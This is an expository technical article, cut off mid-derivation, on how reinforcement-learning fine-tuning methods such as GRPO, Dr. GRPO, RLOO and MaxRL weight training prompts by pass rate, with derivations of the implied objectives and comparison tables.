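# Weighting easy or hard prompts in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of reasoning models

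## How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning gives each prompt a weight

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers usually train a network to predict text, often fine-tune it on worked solutions, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model generates its own answers, and the training algorithm makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can grade the answers by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and they call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

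The training problems, or prompts, vary widely in difficulty for a given model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, examined 215,608 problems from Big-Math, a public collection, each of which the open model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. The model solved 7.2 per cent of them every time and 4.0 per cent never, with the rest spread broadly in between. A training algorithm has to combine the results from all these prompts into one change to the model's parameters, and some prompts will count for more than others. Designers sometimes choose these weights explicitly, but often the weights result from a step that looks like routine normalisation. Researchers disagree about whether the weights should favour prompts that the model usually fails or those it usually solves.

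### One training step

Most current algorithms share a recipe, which Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, set out along these lines:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Have the current model write several complete answers to each prompt. Each answer is a rollout, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a group.
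3. Check every rollout and give it a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Convert the rewards into advantages. An advantage is a signed number: a positive one makes its rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and its size sets how strongly.
5. Update the parameters by adding up the rollouts' gradients, each multiplied by its advantage.

In one of their experiments a step uses 512 prompts with 16 rollouts apiece, so the model writes 8,192 answers for a single update.

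The weights arise in the fourth step. The most common rule there is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each rollout with its own group:

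advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage.

Two relatives of GRPO leave out the division. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), in the form that *Back to Basics* (2024) brought to language models, compares each rollout with the mean of the other rollouts in its group. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right" and the proposal of *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), subtracts the mean of the whole group and stops there. As Bay and Yearick prove in one line of algebra, the two advantages differ only by the factor (G−1)/G. That factor is the same for every prompt and a small change of learning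 rate absorbs it, so RLOO and Dr. GRPO weight prompts identically. (Dr. GRPO also removes a division by answer length, which affects how long the answers grow.)

### Pass rate, pass@k and entropy

The pass rate p of a prompt is the probability that the current model solves it in one rollout. A prompt is easy if its pass rate is high and hard if it is low, regardless of how difficult a human would find it. Pass rates change as the model learns, so a prompt can start hard and become easy. The algorithm estimates p by sampling G rollouts and computing k/G, where k is the number of correct rollouts.

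Pass@1 is the share of an evaluation's problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent, a problem with pass rate p contributes 1 − (1−p)^k to the average that gives pass@k. The same increase in p can affect the two measures differently. Raising one problem from p = 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to pass@1 as raising another from 0.8 to 0.9. With eight attempts, however, the hard problem's chance of at least one success rises from 57 to 83 per cent, while the easy problem's chance barely changes because it was already above 99.99 per cent.

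Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0.69 when the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and falls to 0.06 when the split is 99 per cent to 1. Researchers track average entropy during training as a sign of exploration, because a model with very low entropy writes nearly the same rollout each time and stops finding new solutions.

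### Deriving the weight

The prompt weights follow from a few lines of calculus. The gradient of a rollout's log-probability is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that rollout more likely. Let g₊ be the average of these gradients over a prompt's correct rollouts and g₋ the average over its wrong ones.

The pass rate is the total probability of all correct rollouts, and its gradient works out as

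∇p = p · g₊

The probabilities of all rollouts, right and wrong, always sum to 1. No change of parameters can raise all of them together, so the average gradient over all rollouts is zero:

p · g₊ + (1−p) · g₋ = 0

Now split p · g₊ into (1−p) · p · g₊ and p · p · g₊. By the balance equation p · g₊ equals −(1−p) · g₋, which turns the last piece into −p(1−p) · g₋. Adding the pieces gives

∇p = p(1−p) · (g₊ − g₋)

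The term in brackets is a direction that points away from wrong rollouts and towards correct ones. The factor p(1−p) peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The pass rate responds slowly near 0 because the model writes few correct rollouts to reinforce, and near 1 because it writes few wrong ones to suppress.

RLOO and Dr. GRPO follow ∇p as it stands. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is √(p(1−p)). All of them fit the form

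update = c(p) · ∇p = c(p) · p(1−p) · (g₊ − g₋)

where c(p) is the method's multiplier. It is 1 for RLOO and Dr. GRPO and 1/√(p(1−p)) for GRPO. The product c(p) · p(1−p) is the effective weight, a term that follows Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. It is p(1−p) for RLOO and Dr. GRPO and √(p(1−p)) for GRPO. Other choices of c(p) give other methods, and each amounts to maximising a different function of the pass rate.

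The algebra assumes one update per batch of fresh rollouts and omits clipping and a KL penalty, which are both common. Clipping limits how far an update can move a token's probability when the algorithm reuses rollouts. A KL penalty penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself.

### Multiplier versus effective weight

Papers give opposite accounts of how GRPO weights questions by difficulty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes a "question-level difficulty bias" in which questions that are too easy or too hard get a higher weight, because their rewards have a small standard deviation and GRPO divides by it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, makes the same point using a group that splits seven to one. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term "difficulty bias", but for the reverse effect, in which GRPO gives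 disproportionately small weights to the easiest and hardest questions and favours those of medium difficulty. *MCPO* (Liao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adopts the *DisCO* account.

Both descriptions are correct because they concern different quantities. GRPO overweights the easiest and hardest prompts when its multiplier is compared with Dr. GRPO's. It favours middling prompts when its effective weight is compared with that of a method that pushes every prompt equally hard. Three prompts with pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 show the difference.

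| Pass rate | Multiplier, Dr. GRPO and RLOO | Multiplier, GRPO | Effective weight, Dr. GRPO and RLOO | Effective weight, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.33 | 0.09 (21%) | 0.30 (27%) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.25 (58%) | 0.50 (45%) |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.33 | 0.09 (21%) | 0.30 (27%) |

GRPO moves some of the effective weight from the middle prompt to the easy and hard prompts, but the middle prompt still gets the most. Dr. GRPO concentrates more weight on the middle than GRPO does. The hard prompt gets 60 per cent of the middle prompt's weight under GRPO and only 36 per cent under Dr. GRPO, so Li and colleagues are wrong to write that Dr. GRPO's weight "mitigates" the imbalance.

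GRPO pushes less against wrong rollouts in the seven-to-one group than in an evenly split group. Averaged over all eight rollouts, the push is 0.33 in the seven-to-one group and 0.50 in the even one. The seven-to-one group can seem to count for more because its single wrong rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for each of the four wrong rollouts in the even group.

*DARO* (2025), which proposes yet another weighting, uses a third convention. It takes GRPO as the baseline, with a weight of 1, which gives Dr. GRPO a weight of √(p(1−p)), the same expression that Li and colleagues assign to GRPO. Readers therefore need to check what a formula for a "difficulty weight" multiplies.

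Which weighting counts as neutral depends on how progress is measured. The gap g₊ − g₋ is also the gradient of the log-odds of success, log(p/(1−p)), so the multiplier is the value a method assigns to a unit of pass rate, and the effective weight is the value it assigns to a unit of log-odds. If the goal is the largest number of correct answers, Dr. GRPO is unbiased. If progress is measured in log-odds, a rise from 1 to 2 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 67 per cent, since both roughly double the odds, and even GRPO gives too little weight to prompts with pass rates near 0 or 100 per cent. The percentages in the table are shares of the scalar weight only. How far each prompt moves the parameters also depends on the length of its gap, and the gaps of two prompts may point in conflicting directions.

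### Groups that give no gradient

If all rollouts in a group succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a zero-variance group contributes nothing to the update under GRPO, RLOO or Dr. GRPO. For a prompt with success rate p and G rollouts, this happens with probability p^G + (1−p)^G.

A group of rollouts on a hard prompt usually contains no success. With eight rollouts, a prompt at p = 0.01 yields at least one success about 8 per cent of the time, so the algorithm needs an average of 13 visits to get anything to reinforce. At p = 0.1 the figure is 57 per cent. Easy prompts have the opposite problem, since only 57 per cent of groups at p = 0.9 contain a failure. Using the Big-Math pass rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 per cent of groups would have zero variance at G = 8, and 17 per cent even at G = 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*. Larger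 groups cannot help with a prompt that the model never solves. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) conclude more generally that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the algorithm will make progress.

Prompts that the model always or never solves still have an effect if the training objective includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training only on 190 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates, so the problems mainly kept the model from changing.

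Zero-variance groups also make GRPO's tilt towards very easy and very hard prompts weaker than its formula suggests. They don't change the average weighting under Dr. GRPO, where a hard prompt rarely produces a signal but the signal's expected size stays proportional to p(1−p). Under GRPO, those rare signals are scaled up less than the formula implies. Davis and Recht derive the exact multiplier for a group of any size, and it follows from their formula that GRPO's multiplier cannot exceed √(G−1), which is 2.65 for eight rollouts. At p = 0.01, the textbook expression 1/√(p(1−p)) gives about 10, but the true average with eight rollouts is 2.6. For the three prompts in the table, groups of eight bring GRPO's shares to about 24, 53 and 24 per cent, roughly halfway between the shares given by its textbook formula and those of Dr. GRPO.

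Bay and Yearick find the same on realistic pass rates. They call a prompt extreme if its pass rate is below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the limit of very large groups, extreme prompts receive 13.9 per cent of the total effective weight under Dr. GRPO and 24.7 per cent under GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3 and 17.0 per cent. Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so the result confirms the weight calculation but does not show how prompts affect one another inside a real network. Training runs on real models in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) are consistent with this result early in training. With groups of eight, many groups had zero variance, and the prompts that produced a gradient had such similar pass rates that dividing by each group's own standard deviation had almost the same effect as dividing by one common value.

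### Other ways to shift the emphasis

Changing c(p) in the loss is the most direct way to reweight prompts and requires no extra computation. With most rules, it affects only groups that already contain a signal. A few rules, including some that Heckel and colleagues propose, give wrong rollouts a negative advantage even when the whole group fails.

Sampling some prompts more often than others also weights them, before the loss is computed. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained on prompts sampled in proportion to 1−p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this amounts to multiplying each prompt's gradient by 1−p. Combined with GRPO, this sampling would change the shares of the three prompts in the table from 27, 45 and 27 per cent to about 49, 45 and 5. Unlike a loss weight, it also gives hard prompts more rollouts, and so more chances of a success.

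Filtering either keeps a prompt or drops it entirely. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. Other filters keep only prompts whose pass rates fall within a set range. A curriculum keeps the same prompts but changes their order. This also changes their weights, because a prompt often has a higher pass rate when it appears later in training.

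The number of rollouts can also vary from prompt to prompt. At p = 0.01, increasing the number from 8 to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from 8 to 47 per cent. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO needs 11 rollouts to reach 95 per cent of its large-group gradient on a prompt at p = 0.5, and 69 on a prompt at p = 0.05. The extra rollouts also give the prompt more weight if the loss averages over all rollouts in the batch, but not if it averages within each prompt first. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) lists several methods that divide rollouts unevenly among prompts, some to reduce gradient noise and others to raise the odds of a useful group.

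Every method that targets difficulty relies on an estimate of the pass rate. *FADE* (2026) treats this dependence as common to the whole family of schedulers. The estimates are poor, as Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) show in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*. They labelled prompts with a measured pass rate of 0.1 or less as hard, repeated the labelling, and compared the resulting sets. With 8 to 16 rollouts per prompt, the overlap was only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means identical sets. They project that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per prompt, far more than a training run can normally use.

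### The case for hard prompts and the case for easy ones

One argument for favouring hard prompts is that many of the remaining errors are on them. Late in one of the runs by Heckel and colleagues, many prompts still had very low pass rates, and GRPO and RLOO give such prompts little effective weight. Successes on them are scarce, and Li and colleagues argue that when one attempt in ten succeeds, the algorithm should take full advantage of that success. Hard prompts also offer the most room to improve pass@k. The usual objection is that a gradient based on one lucky rollout is unreliable. Progress on such prompts is also slow. When Chakma and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO, a set of prompts that earlier work had called unlearnable improved, but at about a third of the rate of the prompts labelled learnable and a ninth of the rate of the easy ones.

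The argument for giving easy prompts more weight is that it helps the model keep what it has learned. All prompts share the same parameters, so an update that helps one can lower the pass rate of another, an effect known as interference. A prompt that the model always solves produces no gradient to counter this. In a run by Liao and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter model and 16 rollouts per prompt, prompts with 16 correct rollouts grew to about a quarter of each batch. After one further training step, the model's accuracy on them averaged about 95 per cent. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, but some of it must be a selection effect. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.95 has a 44 per cent chance of getting 16 out of 16, and its expected score on a second try would be below 100 per cent even if the model had not changed. Their other objection, which does not depend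 on that measurement, is that GRPO gives a prompt less weight as its pass rate p approaches 1, even though the model still fails a prompt at p = 0.9 one time in ten.

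## Mathematical analysis: what each weighting asks the model to maximise

For every multiplier c(p), there is a matching objective, a function of the pass rate. The algorithm increases the average of this function over the training prompts. Two groups found this correspondence independently in 2025. Davis and Recht used it to explain existing algorithms. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also used it to derive algorithms from chosen objectives, which they call surrogate rewards because the algorithm optimises them instead of plain accuracy.

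### From a multiplier to an objective

The result rests on the chain rule. For any smooth function h of the pass rate,

∇h(p) = h′(p) · ∇p

where h′ is the slope of h. A method that multiplies ∇p by c(p) is therefore climbing the function whose slope is c(p), and integrating c(p) gives that function. Over a whole training set, the method climbs the average of h(p).

Some methods scale correct and wrong rollouts by different amounts, so that the update for a prompt is w₊(p) · g₊ − w₋(p) · g₋. The identities from the previous section give g₊ = ∇p/p and g₋ = −∇p/(1−p). Substituting them yields the general rule of Thrampoulidis and colleagues:

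h′(p) = w₊(p)/p + w₋(p)/(1−p)

Plain REINFORCE, from which these algorithms derive, reinforces correct rollouts and ignores wrong ones, so w₊ = p and w₋ = 0. Dr. GRPO uses p(1−p) for both weights, so it also pushes against wrong rollouts. The slope is 1 in each case, so the two methods have the same objective, but REINFORCE is noisier.

The rule above assumes very large groups. For a group of G rollouts, Davis and Recht single out one rollout and count the correct answers, s, among the other G−1. The multiplier is the difference between the advantage that rollout would get if correct and the advantage it would get if wrong, averaged over s. Under Dr. GRPO those advantages are 1 − (s+1)/G and −s/G. They differ by 1 − 1/G whatever s is, so apart from this scale factor Dr. GRPO has the same objective at every group size. Under GRPO the difference depends on s, and the objective changes with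 the group size and with the small constant added to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that a larger constant moves GRPO's objective towards Dr. GRPO's.

### The main objectives

For Dr. GRPO and RLOO, c(p) = 1 and the objective is p itself. These methods maximise average pass@1 on the training prompts.

For GRPO, c(p) = 1/√(p(1−p)) and the objective is 2 arcsin √p. By the chain rule, the derivative of this objective with respect to p is 2 · 1/√(1−p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1−p)), which matches c(p). Statisticians have long used this function to keep sampling variance roughly constant. A pass rate estimated from G rollouts has a variance of p(1−p)/G, which depends on p, whereas the arcsine of its square root has a variance of about 1/(4G) at most values of p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this property makes training more stable, and Davis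 and Recht say they are not sure why the function would be a good choice.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduced MaxRL, which maximises log p (the natural logarithm). The slope of log p is 1/p, so the multiplier grows without limit as a prompt gets harder.

Maximising pass@k directly means maximising 1 − (1−p)^k, which gives a multiplier of k(1−p)^(k−1). This is k times the probability that the other k−1 attempts all fail. A success adds to pass@k only in that case, so the multiplier drops sharply once a prompt is moderately easy.

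The same recipe can also produce objectives that favour easy prompts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give the family p^q/q, which favours easy prompts when q is above 1. Another example is −log(1−p), the mirror image of log p. Its slope, 1/(1−p), grows without limit as the model's accuracy on a prompt approaches 100%.

The table compares the five objectives. The shares show how each objective divides the effective weight among three prompts with pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, assuming very large groups. The last two columns show how much each objective increases when one prompt's pass rate rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.90 to 0.91.

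| Objective | Multiplier | Effective weight | Shares at 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9 (%) | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.90 → 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (Dr. GRPO, RLOO) | 1 | p(1−p) | 21 / 58 / 21 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | 1/√(p(1−p)) | √(p(1−p)) | 27 / 45 / 27 | 0.083 | 0.034 |
| log p (MaxRL) | 1/p | 1−p | 60 / 33 / 7 | 0.69 | 0.011 |
| 1 − (1−p)^8 (pass@8) | 8(1−p)^7 | 8p(1−p)^8 | 96 / 4 / 0 | 0.072 | 0.000000006 |
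| −log(1−p) | 1/(1−p) | p | 7 / 33 / 60 | 0.010 | 0.105 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because changing the learning rate can rescale a whole row. Under log p, the hard prompt's gain is worth about 63 times the easy prompt's. Under −log(1−p), the easy prompt's gain is worth about ten times the hard prompt's. Under GRPO, the hard prompt's gain is also worth more, but only because 0.01 is closer to 0 than 0.90 is to 1. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is worth the same 0.083.

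Pass@8 gives almost all its weight to the prompt with p = 0.1. Its effective weight peaks at p = 1/9 and falls for harder prompts, so a prompt with p = 0.01 gets only about a fifth of the weight of one with p = 0.1. Under log p, the effective weight keeps rising as p falls to 0.

Estimating the pass@k multiplier from a group of rollouts makes the weight on easier prompts drop abruptly to zero. The unbiased estimator that Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive calculates, for each correct rollout, the probability that k−1 rollouts drawn from the rest of the group would all be wrong. With 16 rollouts and k = 8, a prompt with ten or more correct answers gets no weight, because the group contains fewer than seven wrong answers.

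Chen and colleagues had earlier built a gentler version by adjusting GRPO's advantages. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that its objective is proportional to the arcsine of the square root of pass@k. For k = 8 this gives the three prompts shares of 73, 26 and less than 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues judged that such a rule could still remove useful signal from easier prompts, so they blended it with ordinary GRPO. Except when k is small relative to the group, the blend is almost the same as multiplying GRPO's gradient by 1−p, which is also the effect of Kimi k1.5's sampling rule. The matching objective is

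arcsin √p + √(p(1−p))

The first term is half of GRPO's objective. The second peaks at p = 0.5, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret it as a regulariser that discourages the model from fitting the training problems too closely. The sum still peaks at p = 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also propose a bonus for uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct. A strong enough bonus moves the peak below p = 1, so the objective is highest at less than perfect accuracy on the training prompts.

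### How log p combines pass@k for every k

The logarithm has a series expansion in the failure rate:

log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …]

Each power (1−p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, or 1 − pass@k. Taking gradients gives the identity behind MaxRL:

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The multipliers confirm this, because the k-th term contributes (1/k) · k(1−p)^(k−1) = (1−p)^(k−1), and these contributions form a geometric series that sums to 1/p. Dr. GRPO keeps only the first term, which is why Tajwar and colleagues describe ordinary reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood.

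Stopping the series after T terms gives the multiplier

c(p) = (1 − (1−p)^T)/p

which approaches T, instead of infinity, as p goes to 0. The number of rollouts determines T. Since ∇p = p · g₊, the gradient of log p is simply g₊, the average gradient of the correct rollouts. A simple estimator therefore adds up the gradients of the correct rollouts and divides by the number of correct rollouts, where REINFORCE would divide by G. If no rollout is correct, it makes no update. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the average of this estimator is exactly the series with T = G. Davis and Recht had derived the same objective for a form of rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune a model on its own correct answers.

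The practical algorithm also subtracts the group mean to reduce noise, so the advantage is (reward − mean)/mean. It skips groups without a success, which removes one term and leaves T = G−1. With eight rollouts, the multiplier at p = 0.01 is 6.8 instead of 100. The effective-weight shares of the three prompts are then about 44, 47 and 9 per cent, so the middle prompt still gets slightly more than the hard one. With sixteen rollouts, the shares are 54, 38 and 8 per cent. Extra rollouts therefore change the objective in MaxRL, whereas in Dr. GRPO they only make the gradient less noisy.

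Davis and Recht describe how to follow log p exactly by sampling until the model has produced a fixed number of correct answers. At p = 0.01, each correct answer takes 100 rollouts on average.

Heckel and colleagues propose a rule, Linear-REINFORCE, that uses the same advantage as MaxRL but gives every rollout in a failed group an advantage of −1 instead of skipping the group. By Davis and Recht's formula, this restores the missing term and makes T equal to G. With eight rollouts, the highest possible multiplier rises from 7 to 8. On a prompt the model can never solve, the penalties cancel on average, because no parameter change can make all rollouts less likely at once. The average gradient therefore gives little reason to expect much from penalising failed groups, although individual updates are not zero and could still affect exploration.

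The mirror-image objective has a matching expansion:

−log(1−p) = p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …

Here p^k is the probability that k attempts all succeed, so the objective rewards reliability, whereas log p rewards coverage. The objective's gradient is −g₋, which depends only on the wrong rollouts. The corresponding estimator would divide by the number of wrong rollouts, so a single wrong rollout in a group of eight would count as much as seven wrong rollouts combined in another group of eight.

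Tajwar and colleagues present log p as the principled choice because a maths problem with one known answer resembles a labelled example in supervised learning, where training normally maximises the log-probability of the correct label. The pass rate p is the probability of the correct answer, summed over every chain of reasoning that leads to it. In an image-classification test where exact maximum-likelihood training was possible, MaxRL came close to it when given enough rollouts.

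Davis and Recht object that log p can't naturally be read as a likelihood unless there is a single correct response, and many programming tasks accept countless different programs. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *CurveRL* that the classical guarantees for maximum likelihood concern data from a fixed population, whereas a model in reinforcement learning generates its own training data, whose distribution shifts as the model learns. These guarantees therefore don't show that log p will work better in practice, though it may.

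The correspondence between multipliers and objectives holds only for rewards of 0 or 1. Heckel and colleagues point out that with graded rewards, GRPO's normalisation no longer corresponds to maximising any function of the average reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends log p to graded rewards by averaging, over all thresholds between 0 and 1, the log-probability that the reward exceeds the threshold. When rewards can only be 0 or 1, every threshold gives log p.

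### Bias in the measured pass rate

Rules that depend on p have to use the pass rate measured in a group, which is systematically wrong in the groups that produce a gradient. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this error. For a prompt with p = 0.1 and eight rollouts, the measured pass rate averages 0.1 over all groups. But 43 per cent of groups contain no success and drop out as zero-variance groups. All the successes are in the remaining 57 per cent, where the measured rate averages 0.1/0.57, or about 0.18. At p = 0.01 this average is 0.13, since a mixed group of eight has at least one success. The error is reversed for easy prompts, so at p = 0.9 the measured rate in mixed groups averages about 0.82.

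The error also affects the advantages. Under Dr. GRPO, a correct rollout at p = 0.1 would get an advantage of 0.90 if the baseline were the true pass rate, but with the group mean it gets 0.79 on average. Likewise, a wrong rollout at p = 0.9 gets −0.79 on average instead of −0.90. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns too little from hard prompts and over-exploits easy ones.

This conclusion does not follow for Dr. GRPO. The ratio of 0.79 to 0.90 is 7/8, which is the constant factor (G−1)/G between Dr. GRPO and RLOO, so it does not change the relative weight of prompts. Wrong rollouts at p = 0.1 get −0.17 in mixed groups instead of −0.10, which makes up for getting nothing in groups where every rollout fails. Yang and colleagues state that the bias disappears when the average includes zero-variance groups. Under GRPO, however, small groups give very easy and very hard prompts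 less weight than the large-group formula implies, as shown in the previous section.

To correct the bias, Yang and colleagues propose history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW). The algorithm keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy across recent batches. It moves C towards the accuracy of each new batch, and moves it faster when recent estimates have fluctuated more. It then compares a prompt's measured pass rate p̂ with C and multiplies each rollout's advantage by

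λ · exp(±|p̂ − C|)

where λ is a constant that the developer sets. The sign is positive for correct rollouts on prompts below C and for wrong rollouts on prompts above C. It is negative for all other rollouts. Suppose C is 0.5, λ is 1 and one rollout in eight is correct. GRPO's advantage for the success rises from 2.65 to 3.85, and the advantage for each failure shrinks from −0.38 to −0.26.

Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable λ brings the advantages closer to their true values, and they report higher scores on maths and programming benchmarks. However, the suitable range depends on each group's measured pass rate, while λ is the same for all groups. The correction favours hard prompts, but it also strengthens the penalty for a rare failure on an easy one. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, it changes the wrong answer's advantage from −2.65 to −3.85. According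 to Thrampoulidis and colleagues' general rule, prompts with pass rates of 0.125 and 0.875 would both get 1.36 times GRPO's usual multiplier in large groups. With C at 0.5, HA-DW therefore increases the extra weight that GRPO already gives to very easy and very hard prompts.

### Limits of the analysis

All five objectives in the table increase with p, so a model that solved every prompt every time would maximise all of them. With only one training prompt, maximising any of them is the same as maximising p. Davis and Recht compare the choice to that between hinge loss and logistic loss. Both are standard for training classifiers, and they give the same solution when a straight boundary can separate the classes. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function of p to p itself, though they expect the best choice to vary with the task.

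The choice matters when the model cannot reach perfect accuracy everywhere, because it has too little capacity or data, or because training stops first. Suppose an update can double a hard prompt's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 only by making an easy prompt worse, and that the easy prompt starts at 0.90. The objectives differ widely in how far the easy prompt could fall before the average objective went down:

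| Objective | Lowest acceptable pass rate for the easy prompt |
|---|---|
| −log(1−p) | 0.899 |
| p | 0.89 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 0.87 |
| log p | 0.45 |
| pass@8 | 0.28 |

Under log p, one extra success per hundred attempts on the hard prompt would justify 45 extra failures per hundred on the easy one. Such trade-offs may be hard to avoid. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as shifting probability among solution strategies that all prompts share, and proves that once strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 lowers some prompt's pass rate.

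The acceptable trade-off depends on how the model is used. A user who can check many answers automatically may want coverage, while a user who sees a single answer needs reliability. Sun and colleagues define a prompt's optimal weight as the rate at which a chosen measure of utility rises with the prompt's pass rate. Every objective in the table is therefore optimal for its own utility, and the definition gives no basis for choosing among them. Their proposal, CurveRL, weights a prompt by how its pass rate ranks against other prompts' and by how many prompts have similar rates.

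Zheng (2026) argues in *RL2ML* that closeness to log p does not determine which weighting is best either. Zheng studies multipliers of the form p^(−γ), which give Dr. GRPO at γ = 0, log p at γ = 1 and a stronger emphasis on hard prompts above that. Larger multipliers also produce larger updates, so a fair comparison has to hold the size of the update fixed. Zheng does this for one small step, under the simplifying assumption that prompts do not share parameters. In that setting, the best multiplier is the slope of the evaluation measure with respect to p, which is 1 for pass@1 and k(1−p)^(k−1) for pass@k. For pass@1 on the training prompts, favouring hard or easy prompts therefore has no advantage in that one step over weighting all prompts equally.

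A high γ also makes updates noisier. At γ = 1, any group with at least one success moves the model along the average gradient of its correct rollouts at full weight, however few they are. At γ = 2, a group with one success in eight gets 4.5 times that weight, even though its gradient comes from a single correct answer. Zheng shows that the noise grows with γ, fastest on prompts with low pass rates. Any argument for a multiplier other than the slope of the evaluation measure therefore has to rely on effects outside this one-step calculation, such as the result of many updates or the model's performance on new problems.

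## Mathematical analysis: which weighting reaches a target pass rate soonest

A weighting that is no better for a single update may still be better over a whole training run. Heckel and colleagues compare how quickly different multipliers raise one prompt from a low pass rate to a target. GRPO's multiplier needs the fewest updates, but a multiplier that favours hard prompts needs the fewest rollouts. Both results depend on how the comparison limits the size of the updates.

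### The pass-rate equation

The analysis ignores the network's parameters and assumes that each update directly sets new answer probabilities for the prompt. The new probabilities maximise the expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the model's previous answer probabilities. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, so a larger β means smaller steps. The analysis also assumes infinitely large groups, so p is known exactly.

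The solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(advantage/β) and rescales the total to 1. A correct answer has the advantage c(p)(1−p) and a wrong one has −c(p)p. These differ by c(p), so the odds of success grow by a factor of exp(c(p)/β):

new log-odds = old log-odds + c(p)/β

If the steps are small, a smooth curve can replace them. A small rise in log-odds raises p by p(1−p) times as much, which gives the differential equation

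dp/dt = p(1−p) · c(p) / β

Here t counts updates. The pass rate p therefore rises at a speed equal to the effective weight divided by β. Under RLOO, p follows an S-shaped logistic curve that approaches 1 but never reaches it. Under GRPO, arcsin √p rises at a constant rate, and p reaches 1 after a finite number of updates.

The equation extends earlier work by Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which analysed GRPO with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. In that version, each step starts again from the reference:

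new log-odds = reference log-odds + c(p)/β

The steps do not accumulate, so the pass rate can settle below 1. With β = 1 and a reference pass rate of 0.1, it rises to 0.76, then falls to 0.53 and then 0.45, where it stays. Mroueh proves that any such resting point is higher than the reference pass rate, and describes a penalty relative to the previous model as a technically challenging extension. Heckel and colleagues use this penalty, drop the reference model and allow any multiplier.

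Mroueh also tracked the pass rates of individual prompts while training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems. Some climbed quickly to 1, some oscillated, and those that started at zero barely moved. Heckel and colleagues' equation cannot produce oscillations, because its pass rate only rises.

### Fewest updates

Doubling c(p) halves the time to any target, so a comparison of multipliers needs a limit on their size. Heckel and colleagues fix the total weight over the path from the starting pass rate p₀ to the target p*:

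∫ c(p) dp = 1

Since c(p) is the slope of the method's objective, this lets every method raise its own objective by the same amount along the way.

The number of updates is the integral of 1/speed:

T = β ∫ dp / (p(1−p) · c(p))

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (∫ √(f·g))² ≤ ∫ f · ∫ g for positive functions f and g, with equality only when they are proportional. Take f = 1/(p(1−p)·c(p)) and g = c(p). The multiplier cancels in the product f·g, and the budget makes ∫ g equal to 1, so

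T ≥ β · (∫ dp / √(p(1−p)))²

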